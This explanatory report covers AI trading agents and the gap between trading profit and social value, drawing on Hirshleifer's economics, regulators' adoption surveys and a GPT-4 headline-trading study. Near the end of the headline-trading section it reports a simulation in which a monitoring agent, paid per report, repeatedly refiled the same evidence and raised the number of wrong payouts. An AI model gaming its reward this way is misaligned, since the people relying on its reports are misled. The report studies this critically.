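# When AI trading agents earn profits without creating social value

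## Trading profits, who pays for them, and what AI trading agents do

An AI trading agent is software that chooses and places trades in a financial market by itself, using strategies it has learned or reasoned out rather than rules a person wrote. Like a human trader, it can make money by doing something useful for other people, such as taking on a risk they don't want. It can also make money just by taking it from whoever is on the other side of the trade, and you can't tell from its account balance which of the two it did.

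Economists have studied this difference since 1971, when Jack Hirshleifer published a paper on the private and social value of information. *Private gain* is what a trader earns after paying its own costs. *Social value* is the change in everyone's total welfare after subtracting the cost of the resources used. A trade can bring a substantial private gain and still have negative social value.

### How a trade happens

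A trader who wants to buy or sell sends an *order* to an exchange. A limit order sets a price and stays open until somebody accepts it, while a market order takes the best price available at that moment. Many of the open orders come from *market makers*, firms that offer to buy and sell the same asset throughout the day and hope to earn the difference between the two prices. If the best offer to buy a share is $99.90 and the best offer to sell one is $100.10, the 20-cent gap is the *spread*. *Liquidity* is the ease of trading quickly at a price close to the current one. Two signs of it are a narrow spread and the ability to sell a large block of shares without pushing the price down much.

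Part of the spread pays for the market maker's staff and machines and for the risk of holding shares overnight. Another part covers *adverse selection*, the loss from trading with someone who knows more. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $99 or $101, with equal odds, and one customer in ten already knows which. The other nine are *noise traders*, people who trade for reasons other than information, such as needing cash for a house or having a bonus to invest. Half of them buy and half sell, whatever the share is worth.

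If the true value is $101, the informed customers all buy, so 55 of every 100 orders are purchases, compared with 45 if it is $99. A purchase is therefore weak evidence that the share is worth $101, and the average value of a share after a purchase order is 0.55 × $101 + 0.45 × $99 = $100.10. A market maker who sells for less than that loses money over time. By the same reasoning, it can pay a seller at most $99.90. So even a market maker with no costs, facing fierce competition, needs a 20-cent spread to avoid losing money.

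An informed customer who buys a $101 share for $100.10 gains 90 cents. Each noise trader loses 10 cents on average, and there are nine of them for every informed customer, so together they lose 90 cents. The market maker breaks even. The informed customer's profit therefore comes from the noise traders, even though the customer never trades with them.

### The accounting

Two lines of accounting keep profit and value apart:

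**Private gain = transfers received + the agent's share of new surplus − its own costs**

**Social value = total new surplus − all resource costs**

A *transfer* is money that moves from one trader to another and leaves the total unchanged. *New surplus* is how much better off the agent's trading makes people, in money terms, before costs. *Resource costs* are the labour, chips and electricity that could have been used for something else. Profit minus social value equals the transfers the agent receives, minus the surplus that goes to other people, plus the resource costs that fall on other people.

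Suppose an AI trading agent parses a company's earnings release and buys 10,000 shares at $100.00 from a market maker that has not yet updated its price. One second later, other traders have read the release and the shares trade at $100.50. The agent has gained $5,000 and the market maker has lost $5,000. The agent's data, computing and staff cost $3,000 for this trade, and the market maker spends another $500 on faster equipment to avoid similar losses. Nobody builds or cancels a factory because the price moved a second sooner, so the trade creates no new surplus. After these expenses, the agent has made $2,000 and the market maker has lost $5,500, which leaves society $3,500 poorer.

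In a contrasting trade, a pension fund needs cash today, and selling today rather than next week is worth $6,000 to it. The agent is the only buyer available. It buys 10,000 shares at 30 cents below the going price, holds them overnight at a cost of $1,000, and sells them the next day at the going price. The $3,000 discount pays the agent for a service the fund wanted, so it counts as part of the new surplus the trade creates.

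| | Buying before the price updates | Buying from the pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers received | $5,000 | $0 |
| Total new surplus | $0 | $6,000 |
| Agent's share of it | $0 | $3,000 |
| Agent's own costs | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Other people's resource costs | $500 | $0 |
| **Private gain** | **$2,000** | **$2,000** |
| **Social value** | **−$3,500** | **$5,000** |

Software trained to maximise profit would treat these two trades as equally good.

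The entries in such a table depend on what would have happened without the agent, which is usually hard to know. If another buyer had been ready to pay the pension fund almost the same price, the fund would have sold anyway. The agent would then have added almost no value, and most of its $3,000 would be a transfer from the buyer it beat.

New surplus can also be negative. In the spread example, someone who would gain only 8 cents a share from trading won't pay 10 cents to do it, so they stay out and the 8 cents is lost without anyone else gaining it. This is one way that transfers, which don't themselves change the total surplus, end up reducing it.

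The accounting also weighs every dollar equally, so money moving from pensioners to a hedge fund counts as zero. One can reasonably object that this transfer is unfair, but who should have the money is a separate question from whether trading creates wealth.

### Three services that trading can provide

Trading can have positive social value because it does more than move money around. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, lists wealth formation, risk-sharing and the allocation of capital to its most productive use as benefits of well-functioning markets. To account for this value, it helps to sort the sources of new surplus by the service a trader performs.

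One service is sharing risk. A wheat farmer who fears a fall in prices can agree today on a price for the autumn harvest, and a miller who fears a rise can take the other side. When autumn arrives, one of them will have done worse than if they had waited. Both still benefited from the contract, because it removed the risk each of them feared. A speculator who takes on the farmer's risk when no miller is available provides the same service for a fee.

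The agent supplied liquidity to the pension fund. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so someone has to take the other side in the meantime. This creates value when it allows trades that wouldn't otherwise happen, or makes trades happen sooner or use fewer resources. A narrower spread on trades that would have happened anyway is mostly a transfer from market makers to their customers.

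The remaining service is informing decisions. A mining company looks at the copper price before it opens a mine, and investors look at a share price before they put new money into a firm. A trader who discovers that a company is failing and sells its shares pushes the price towards the company's true value, and may stop others from putting more money into it. In this accounting, a more accurate price creates value only if it changes someone's decision, no matter how much the trader earned by correcting it.

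### Why profit tracks value in a bakery

In most of the economy, people have good reason not to worry much about the gap between profit and value, because a business's profit is decent evidence that the business is useful. For example, a baker spends $3 on flour, rent and labour and sells a loaf for $4 to a customer who would have paid $5. The baker and the customer each gain $1, so the loaf has created $2 of value. If a rival finds a way to bake the same loaf for $2, it earns an extra dollar of profit by freeing a dollar's worth of flour and labour for other uses.

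Economists' welfare theorems state this argument formally. Under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, take these theorems as the natural benchmark for markets in which AI agents buy and sell for people. The theorems assume that nobody is large enough to move prices, that buyers and sellers know what they are exchanging, and that their dealings don't harm bystanders. They also assume a market for everything people care about, including protection against each kind of risk.

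All of these conditions can fail in trading. The bakery customer can see the loaf, but the market maker that sold at $100.00 could not tell that the shares were already worth $100.50, and would have refused the trade if it had known. Both sides agreed to the trade, but their agreement doesn't show that both benefit unless both know roughly what they are getting.

Other traders also pay, because a market maker that keeps losing to better-informed traders widens its spread for everyone. Some traders are large enough to move prices, and some do it on purpose. News that comes out before people can insure against it can destroy a market for risk. This problem is related to *foreknowledge*, Hirshleifer's word for knowing early what everyone will soon know.

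Trading also has a timing problem that baking mostly lacks, since a baker who copies another still has to produce bread. A trader who gets to a mispriced share a millisecond before a rival earns the whole profit, although the rival would have corrected the price a millisecond later. The trader's profit can therefore be far larger than the social value of correcting the price that much sooner.

Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI agent's choices may differ from what its owner wants, because nobody can specify their wishes completely. The owner may then get a bad deal, and if enough agents make the same mistakes, prices stop reflecting what people want. Mistakes don't distort prices in this way if each buyer is too small to move the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Hadfield and Koh are writing about shopping, but the point seems to apply to trading too, where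 firms that use similar models and data could easily err in the same direction.

### What counts as an AI trading agent

People use "AI trading" for very different things. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides the history into algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance, and argues that the main change from one to the next is how much of the decision process the software covers. A program that splits a large order into small ones on a fixed schedule is algorithmic trading. Even if it runs very fast, it is not an AI trading agent, because a person wrote the rule.

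*Reinforcement learners* come closest to the textbook idea of an agent. The software observes the state of the market, takes an action such as posting a price, receives a reward, and learns to repeat well-rewarded actions more often. In Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, the program estimates the payoff of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every try. The designer chooses the reward, which in trading is usually some version of profit, but doesn't have to specify where the profit should come from and normally doesn't.

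*Language-model agents* work with text as well as numbers. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, defines AI agents as language models with access to external tools, for instance to run code, use the internet or perform trades. Gong breaks such a system into four layers: gathering data, reasoning about it, forming a strategy, and executing under controls. Gong gives the example of TradingAgents, a 2025 research design in which separate language-model agents play analyst, trader and risk manager. Another 2025 project, When Agents Trade, tests such agents live in stock and crypto markets.

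*Machine-learning forecasters inside ordinary algorithms* are a borderline case of AI trading agents. A model might predict the next minute's price, and a human-written rule turns the prediction into an order. The Trade's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders* describes a common use, in which brokers estimate how far a client's large order will move the price against the client and try to reduce that cost. The whole system starts to look like an agent if the learned part effectively decides what to trade and when, rather than only supplying one number to a fixed procedure.

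### How much autonomy firms allowed in late 2026

The AFM found in a 2023 study that machine learning was already widespread in algorithmic trading, with models that combine signals from many assets to predict short-term price moves. Reinforcement learning was much less common, at least until recently. Bagattini (2024), an economist at ESMA, called it "still rare in practice" in a June 2024 talk. In April 2026 the AFM judged fully autonomous trading by AI agents "not widespread". Agents also could not reach the markets directly, because they had to go through brokers and the trading venues' own controls.

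The most detailed counts come from a survey that ESMA and national regulators ran in the third quarter of 2025. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that 728 firms responded and listed 836 uses of AI. Only 10 of these were algorithmic trading and 3 were high-frequency trading. Agentic systems made up 17% of the uses, mostly for internal work. Firms described about a tenth of these systems as highly autonomous, which is around 14 across all types of work.

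These numbers probably understate AI use in trading. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes that the survey asked each firm for at most three main uses, so a bank with dozens of models might have left out trading. The sample was also uneven, with 184 respondents from Portugal and 135 from Malta but only 8 from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest proprietary trading firms have their headquarters. A third of the firms had ten employees or fewer.

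French results support the same conclusion, though they are not independent evidence, because the French regulator gathered them as part of the same exercise. According to the AMF's *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), 90% of the financial firms that answered used AI or planned to within a year. Yet of 106 uses they described in detail, 8% involved agentic systems, whose autonomy the firms called fairly limited, and 1% applied directly to providing investment services. One firm had automated part of its trading desk's work with a chatbot that answers clients' requests for price quotes when a deal is unlikely to follow. This frees staff for serious enquiries, but the chatbot does not run its own trading strategy.

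The most recent survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority and based on self-reports from about 100 regulated firms. Jakubowski (2026) covered it in October in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own.

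Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, wrote in July that agents were taking up roles in trading, treasury and wealth management at large American banks. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the previous point, because an agent can work on a trading desk without being authorized to trade. Surveys with questions only about "AI agents in trading" are likely to mix up agents that are authorized to trade with those that aren't.

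St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that institutional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders know their own desks well, but their jobs are at stake, so their forecast deserves less weight than their description of current practice. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, described current practice similarly a week later, with generative AI in production at nearly half of the firms in another survey. Gong also expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents acting as supervised assistants or as execution tools under tight limits.

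All of these surveys cover regulated or established firms. They would miss individuals who run language-model agents through brokerage accounts, and much of the activity in crypto markets, where the AFM found its own example of autonomous trading agents. The number of autonomous agents is therefore uncertain and probably higher than the surveys suggest, even if those at large institutions still control little money.

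Direct evidence on the social value of autonomous trading agents is scarce. Most field data on automated trading come from algorithms whose rules people wrote, and most findings about learning agents come from simulated markets.

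## Profiting from news before it becomes public

There is little direct evidence on autonomous agents, so this section starts with theory. The oldest relevant result is from Hirshleifer's 1971 paper *The Private and Social Value of Information*, which showed that a person can gain a lot by learning something early even if the early knowledge is worth nothing to society as a whole.

### A forecast in an economy of corn

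Hirshleifer's economy has one good, corn, which people consume this year and next. Each person has 100 units this year and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone agrees that a good harvest has a 60% chance. Nobody can plant more corn or store it. Economists call this *pure exchange* because people can trade corn but can't change how much there is.

They trade claims on next year's corn. A good-year claim delivers one unit if the harvest is good and nothing if it is bad, and a bad-year claim does the opposite. They can trade both now, before anyone knows the weather. Hirshleifer also assumes logarithmic utility, which means a 10% increase in someone's corn is worth the same to them whether they have a little or a lot. One extra unit is therefore worth more in a bad year, when people have less corn.

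Since everyone is in the same position, prices must settle where people are content to keep the claims they own. With log utility, a claim's price in this year's corn is the probability that it pays out, multiplied by the corn available this year and divided by the corn available when it pays out. A good-year claim costs 0.6 × 100/200 = 0.3 units, and a bad-year claim costs 0.4 × 100/80 = 0.5 units.

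Then one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. Her 80 bad-year claims will be worthless, so she sells them for 40 units of corn and spends the 40 on 133.3 good-year claims. Next year she eats 333.3 units instead of 200, and everyone else together eats 133.3 units less. If she had learned that the harvest would be bad, she would have sold her good-year claims for 60 units, bought 120 bad-year claims and eaten 200 units instead of 80. Before she hears the forecast, it is worth as much to her as a 96% increase in next year's corn.

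If everyone instead hears the same forecast at the same moment, news of a good harvest raises the price of the good-year claim to 0.5 and lowers the price of the bad-year claim to zero. Nobody will buy the worthless bad-year claims, so everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway, and the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

The informed person can do even better by speculating. She can spend her whole wealth of 200 units on good-year claims at 0.3 each, which buys 666.7 of them, and then tell everyone what she knows. The price rises to 0.5, she sells half of her claims, and she eats 166.7 units this year and 333.3 next year. So she has a strong reason to publicise the news once she has bought. Hirshleifer thought that selling the forecast itself might earn her even more, since her own wealth would no longer limit her profit. But anyone can claim to have a forecast, and buyers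 can't easily check such claims.

### Why people spend money to know early

A trader can profit from early news while leaving society poorer. Suppose a claim pays $1 if some event happens, and it trades at $0.50. A trader who knows that the event will happen buys 20 claims for $10 and collects $20. The trader gains $10 and the sellers lose $10. If the trader spent $4 on staff and computing to make the forecast, the trader's net gain is $6, but society is $4 poorer because the staff and computers could have done something useful instead.

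A trader gains by buying any forecast that costs less than $10, even though any money spent on it is wasted from society's point of view. Competition doesn't fix this. If five traders each have a one-in-five chance of getting the news first, each can reasonably spend up to $2 on trying, and together they may spend the whole $10 on forecasting. Hirshleifer compared this to digging up gold in a country that uses gold as money. The miner gets richer, but prices rise to match the larger stock of money, and the country has no more goods than before.

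### When news destroys insurance

The public forecast was harmless in the corn economy because everyone faced the same harvest and so had no risk to share. When people face different harvests, news can make everyone worse off.

Two farmers with log utility each have an even chance of harvesting 90 units or 10, and when one harvests 90, the other harvests 10. If they agree in advance to pool their harvests, each gets 50 units for certain. But if someone announces the result before they sign, the farmer with 90 units has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even gamble between 90 and 10, which is worth the same to them as a guaranteed √(90 × 10) = 30 units.

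The total harvest is 100 units in both cases, yet the announcement leaves each farmer worse off by the equivalent of 20 units, so both would pay to prevent it. Economists call this loss of insurance the *Hirshleifer effect*, after Hirshleifer's observation that a community of cautious people would pay a well-informed outsider to stay quiet until they had traded.

Private knowledge can do similar damage. If one farmer secretly learns the result, they will offer to pool only when they expect the 10 units. The other farmer, if aware of this, will infer from the offer that their own harvest is the big one, and will refuse. This is adverse selection again, but here it prevents the contract entirely instead of just widening a spread.

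The announcement does no harm if the farmers sign first. Hirshleifer considered this order more realistic, since people trade all the time and have usually adjusted to what they know before the next news comes out. That seems right for most financial news, because investors can hedge on any working day, but it is less convincing for risks that people insure once a season or once a year. A trading agent that predicted harvests several months earlier than anyone else could move crop prices before farmers had hedged, and the more accurate prices would then contribute to the harm.

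### Foreknowledge and discovery

All of these examples involve *foreknowledge*, which is early knowledge of something everyone will soon know anyway. Hirshleifer's standard case is tomorrow's weather. The other kind of information is *discovery*, finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a law of physics or the properties of a material. One of Hirshleifer's examples is an alloy with a melting point high enough to make thermonuclear power cheap, which nobody would know was possible until somebody made it.

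Discovery can be useful, and the traditional worry is that inventors do too little of it because others copy their work. Hirshleifer added that discoverers also have a kind of foreknowledge, because they are the first to know how their discovery will move prices.

Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, in 1794. He then spent years and a lot of money on mostly failed attempts to stop others from using it without paying. The gin was bound to affect the price of cotton, the value of cotton land and of enslaved people, and the prospects of firms that stored and shipped the crop. Whitney knew about the gin before anyone else and could have traded on these effects, though apparently he didn't.

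How much an inventor could make this way has no fixed relation to how useful the invention is. Hirshleifer's example is a minor change in locomotive technology that leads planners to choose a different route for a railway. Land prices along both routes could move by far more than the better locomotive is worth. But an inventor's wealth limits the size of the bet, and other events might move the price the wrong way. Whitney, for example, couldn't be sure what cotton would cost in a year, even though he knew about his gin.

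Hirshleifer (1971) therefore left open whether inventors need patents as well as trading profits. He had been bolder in *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (1967), which concluded that people tend to spend too much on generating information and very likely too little on spreading it. The 1967 paper also suggested that subsidizing industrial espionage might be wise policy, an idea that does not appear in the 1971 paper.

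In trading, the difference between discovery and foreknowledge is a matter of degree and depends on how long the fact would otherwise have stayed hidden. A trader who exposes an accounting fraud ten years before it would have collapsed is close to a discoverer, while one who exposes it the evening before the company confesses has only foreknowledge.

### What the result depends on

The result of zero social value depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that production is fixed. Hirshleifer dropped this assumption by letting everyone give up one unit of corn this year to grow an extra 2.5 units next year, using either a crop that grows only in a good year or one that grows only in a bad year. At the original prices, the good-year crop is worth 0.75 units of this year's corn and the bad-year crop 1.25, so everyone plants for a bad year. Public news that the harvest will be good now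 has social value, because if everyone hears it in time, they switch crops and the community ends up with more corn.

Secret news still has no social value. A person who alone knows that the harvest will be good keeps planting the bad-year crop, because she can sell claims to it for 1.25 units to people who don't know that it will fail. Software trained only on profit would learn to do the same. Other people plant the right crop only after her trading or her announcement has moved the price, which is how prices can guide investment. The secret is still worth far more to her than public news. In a good year she ends up with 337.5 units if she alone knew, and 202.5 if everyone did.

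The model also assumes that no other decision depends on the news. Suppose people could store corn. They wouldn't store any without a forecast, since a stored unit is worth only 0.8 units at the original prices. But if they hear that the harvest will be bad, each can store 10 units and eat 90 in both years, which is a little better than eating 100 and then 80. The forecast helps in this way only if it comes while there is still corn to store. For most financial news, a head start of a few seconds is only long enough to trade.

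The people in Hirshleifer's model also agree on the odds, and dropping this assumption tends to increase the waste. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 from betting won't pay for the race alone, but several owners who are each convinced that their own horse is the fastest will share the cost.

Finally, trading in the model is free and everyone can see all the offers. Hirshleifer accepted that information may benefit everyone if it improves an imperfect market. But informed trading can also make a market worse, because market makers widen their spreads when they fear that some customers already know the news.

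### Selling a two-second head start

The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index provides a test of the theory in which some traders get a piece of news early and everything else about the news stays the same. The university phones American households, asks them how they feel about the economy, and publishes a number that often moves the stock market.

The news company Thomson Reuters paid over $1 million for the exclusive right to distribute the index from 2007. It released the number to its ordinary clients at 9:55:00 a.m., but sent it to a small group of high-speed traders two seconds earlier, in a machine-readable format. According to press reports at the time, about a dozen firms each paid more than $6,000 a month for this service.

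Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, studied how these firms used their two seconds. They looked at 54 releases between January 2009 and June 2013 and at trading in S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. Traders exchanged 2,855 of these contracts, worth about $175 million, in the second that began at 9:54:58, compared with 87 in a normal second.

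The price moved just as quickly. On days with bad news, it fell 10.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in that second, with 89% of the fall in the first 200 milliseconds. On days with good news, it rose 6.9 basis points at a similar speed. The price had stopped reacting to the number by the time the public got it.

One contract was worth about $61,200, and on an average bad-news day traders exchanged 3,342 of them in the first 200 milliseconds. By a rough calculation, the buyers would have lost about $190,000 to the sellers if all of those trades had taken place at the old price. The real figure was probably lower because the price was already moving, but the potential profit still helps explain why a dozen firms would pay.

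The fees were a transfer to Thomson Reuters, not a social cost, and they may have helped pay for the survey. The waste was in the computers and programmers that the firms needed to use the data within 200 milliseconds, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate its size. It is very hard to think of an investment decision that improved because the futures price reflected consumer sentiment two seconds sooner.

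Thomson Reuters suspended the sale in July 2013, under pressure from the New York Attorney General. The burst of trading before 9:55:00 disappeared, and volume in the first second after the news came out fell to 426 contracts. But the end of the sale can't explain the whole drop, because trading on this kind of news had declined in general. Volume also fell by more than three quarters around two surveys of business managers that had never been released early.

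The speed of the price adjustment is more informative. While early access was on sale, prices reacted entirely within the first second. After the sale ended, more than a third of the reaction in the first five seconds came after the first second. For the comparison survey, which covers managers outside manufacturing, this later movement became smaller over the same period. Hu and colleagues conclude that selling early access made prices adjust faster. That is plausible, but more than half of the estimated effect comes from the change in the comparison survey, which is small enough on its own that it could be chance.

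They also argue that the sale did ordinary investors little harm and perhaps some good. The fast traders dealt mostly with each other, the market was calmer a second later, and the public then traded at a correct price. If everyone had received the news at once, the fastest computers would still have reacted first, and they would have had slower investors to trade against. This counts in favour of the arrangement and shows that giving some traders a head start can sometimes protect other investors.

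This argument assumes, however, that everyone else knew about the early release and could stay out of the market for those two seconds. High-speed traders knew, since Thomson Reuters advertised the service to them, but most of the public learned about it from the newspapers in June 2013. In *Tiered Information Disclosure*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) also found less comforting results for individual shares. Traders who accepted other people's quotes during the two seconds made substantial profits at the expense of those who had posted the quotes. Hu and colleagues themselves note that faster price adjustment isn't the same as higher welfare.

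In Britain, ministers and civil servants used to have a much longer head start, seeing official statistics 24 hours before the public did. The Independent's *Office for National Statistics ends controversial 24 hour 'pre-release' of data* reported that more than 100 people received the unemployment figures early, and mentioned long-standing suspicions that some traders were getting them too. The national statistician ended the practice on 1 July 2017 because it damaged public trust in the figures, according to Public Finance's *ONS scraps pre-release access for ministers* (2017).

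Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, examined currency futures around the releases. Until the policy changed in 2017, prices tended to move in the right direction before the figures for inflation, industrial production and retail sales came out. This early movement weakened after the change. That doesn't prove that any particular official leaked, but it fits leaks much better than skilled forecasting, which the new rule would not have stopped. Prices also reflected slightly less information on the day before each release because of the policy, but probably nobody outside the market noticed.

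### A head start from reading headlines

A language model can interpret public news before other investors do, which gives it a head start even without leaked information.

The best-known evidence comes from Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), which the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2026. They collected about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They then prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and classify each headline as good, bad or uncertain news for the company's share price in the short term. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it didn't include the headlines or the price changes that followed.

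According to one headline, the health insurer Cigna had given up its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial sentiment score was positive for Humana, but GPT-4 classified the news as bad because Humana's shareholders could no longer hope for a takeover premium.

GPT-4 was very good at predicting the market's first reaction. For overnight news, a portfolio that bought the good-news shares and bet against the bad-news ones would have gained on 93% of days. Nobody could have earned that money by reading the news, because prices had already moved by the time the market opened. A trader could try to profit only from the *drift*, the further movement in the same direction. Trading on the news at the opening price and closing the positions the same day or the next, depending on when the news came out, returned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.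 The drift lasted about two days.

Before trading costs, the strategy returns about 700% over the whole period. With costs of 0.05% per round trip, the total falls to a little over 300%, with 0.1% to a little over 100%, and with 0.2% the strategy loses money. The drift was also several times stronger in small companies, where large trades move the price most. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have exploited the drift.

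These are profits from foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense. The strategy works only because other investors reach the same conclusion within two days and move the price. The gain comes at the expense of people who trade before the price adjusts, and the trading creates value only if somebody makes a better decision in those two days. That seems unlikely for most headlines. Prices drifted most after news such as executives' trades in their own company's shares and presentations at healthcare conferences. After earnings reports and clinical trial results, which matter more to real investment decisions, the market adjusted almost at once, leaving nothing to earn.

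Lopez-Lira and Tang found that bigger models had higher Sharpe ratios (the average return divided by how much returns vary, scaled to a year). The ratio was 2.97 for GPT-4, 1.66 for its predecessor GPT-3.5, and negative for several older and smaller models. So the profit depends partly on having a better model than other traders, which gives each firm a reason to pay for one even if prices would have been right two days later anyway.

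The strategy also got worse over time:

| Period | Sharpe ratio of the GPT-4 strategy |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest this happened because more investors began to use language models. If many traders act on the same reading of a headline, they push the price to its new level straight away and no drift remains. The paper's theoretical model predicts this, and other research found that hedge funds adopted generative AI rapidly during 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang say changing market conditions could also have contributed.

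The decline looks real, but the evidence that AI caused it is only suggestive. More than half of the fall occurred between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The study used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so no trader could have used it during the period with the highest returns in the table. The first Sharpe ratio also covers a single quarter, and with so few days its standard error is about 2. Unlike the Michigan study, this one has no comparison group unaffected by language models.

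If the explanation is right, investors who used to trade at outdated prices no longer lose money to faster readers. In this report's terms, that is mostly a smaller transfer from slower traders to faster ones. Society would also save resources if firms spent less on reading once everyone could read a headline for a fraction of a cent, but they may spend that money on faster connections and private data instead.

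In the position paper *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), including Lopez-Lira and Tang, apply Hirshleifer's distinction to AI agents and argue that no existing market mechanism aligns private profit with social value. They also simulated a market in which a monitoring agent collected evidence for traders. When the market paid the agent for each report, it repeatedly filed the same evidence, and the number of contracts that paid out on the wrong outcome rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run. Paying only for new evidence avoided this. The test was small and artificial, but paying for new evidence is much closer to rewarding discovery than paying for the number of reports.

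## When trading profits reflect value: better decisions and cheaper trading

The best case for trading profits is that they pay traders to find useful information and to supply liquidity. Hirshleifer's early news was worthless to society because nobody could use it to make a better decision. Some of what traders find out does improve decisions, and they would stop looking for it if they couldn't profit from it. Traders who supply liquidity also have to earn enough to stay in business.

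### Why informed traders have to earn something

If share prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, because it would earn them nothing. Without research, though, that information would never reach prices. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices must stay inaccurate enough for traders who do research to earn back what they spend on it.

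In the example of the share worth either $99 or $101, the market maker sells at $100.10 when one customer in ten is informed, and an informed customer gains 90 cents if the share is worth $101. If the research costs 60 cents per share traded, more people will do it, and the market maker will widen the spread to protect itself. Once 40% of customers are informed, it sells at $100.40, the gain has fallen to 60 cents, and nobody else has a reason to do the research. If every customer were informed, the market maker would charge $101, and nobody could recover the cost of the research.

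When 40% of customers are informed, they only break even. The other 60%, the noise traders, lose 40 cents a share each, or 24 cents averaged over all customers. That is exactly what the informed customers spend on research, so the noise traders pay for it.

Grossman and Stiglitz's own model has no market maker. Cautious traders choose whether to pay a cost *c* for information about an asset, and random changes in supply stop everyone else from working out that information exactly from the price. Traders stop buying information when

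**uncertainty given only the price ÷ uncertainty given the information = e^(2ac)**

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and uncertainty means the variance of what the asset will pay. If research can resolve half of that variance and the right-hand side is 1.2, the price contains 80% of what informed traders know. Halving the cost of research raises this to about 90%. In this model, cheaper research therefore makes prices more informative, as people usually hope AI will do.

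The argument shows that informative prices require profits, but not that such prices are worth their cost. In the share example, society spends 24 cents per share traded to get a more accurate price. That spending is a loss unless the more accurate price helps somebody make a better decision.

### How a share price can change a decision

A company's share price affects investment only if someone who controls money learns from it or has a contract that depends on it. *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency* (Dow and Gorton, 1997) contrasts share prices with the price of fish. When a fishmonger raises the price, some customers buy beef instead, so the price directly determines who gets the fish. But when you buy a company's shares from another investor, the company gets none of your money. Its managers decide how much to invest, and they mostly use retained profits, loans and later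 share issues.

In Dow and Gorton's model, share prices can improve investment decisions in two ways. Traders may know something about a proposed project that the manager doesn't, so a fall in the share price can be a good reason to cancel it. Prices also help shareholders judge managers, who often leave before their investments pay off. A company can't wait ten years to find out whether a manager chose well, so it can tie the manager's pay to the share price instead. This works only if traders have made the effort to evaluate the choice.

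Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, distinguish prices that predict a company's value from prices that give decision-makers information they lacked. Suppose the managers of a drug company know that a trial has failed. An outside trader who works this out and sells the shares makes the price more accurate, but the managers learn nothing from it, although a lender might. If another trader sells because he knows that hospitals won't buy the drug even if it works, he could easily earn the same profit, but the managers may learn something from the fall in price.

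A share price can also be accurate while the company invests badly. Suppose a project costs $100 a share and will return either $150 or $40, with equal odds. It loses $5 on average, so a manager with no other information won't start it. If traders found out which return to expect, and the manager followed the price, the company would gain $50 a share half the time, or $25 on average. But if the manager never invests, the share price doesn't depend on the project, and no trader has a reason to investigate it. The price is then perfectly accurate, because a project that won't happen is worth nothing, but the company misses the $25 average gain. Dow and Gorton show that this outcome, in which traders don't investigate and the manager doesn't invest, can occur in their model exactly when the average project loses money.

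They also point out that a bank could do the same job by hiring loan officers to evaluate projects and monitor managers. So even when a trader's research improves an investment, the social value of that research depends on what a bank or the company would have found out without it.

### Why traders may neglect new projects

Dow, Goldstein and Guembel (2007), in *Incentives for Information Production in Markets where Prices Affect Real Investment*, ask which projects traders will investigate. In their model, each trader can pay to learn whether a project will succeed and then trade up to one unit of the company's shares. Random orders from other people partly hide what the informed traders know. The company looks at the orders and the price, and invests if the probability of success is at least

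**(cost − low return) ÷ (high return − low return)**

For the $100 project, this is 60/110, or about 55%.

Suppose a trader learns that the project will fail and bets against the shares. If this and similar trades push the price low enough, the company cancels the project. This saves the company $60 a share, but the traders earn nothing because the shares' value no longer depends on the project. They make money only if other people's random buying keeps the price up and the company goes ahead with the bad project.

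Now suppose the company has already spent the $100. The return will be $150 or $40 whatever happens to the share price. The first trader to find out which return it will be can buy or sell at the average value of $95 and gain $55 either way. If the project hasn't started and nobody else is investigating it, the trader earns nothing from the same knowledge, because the company won't invest.

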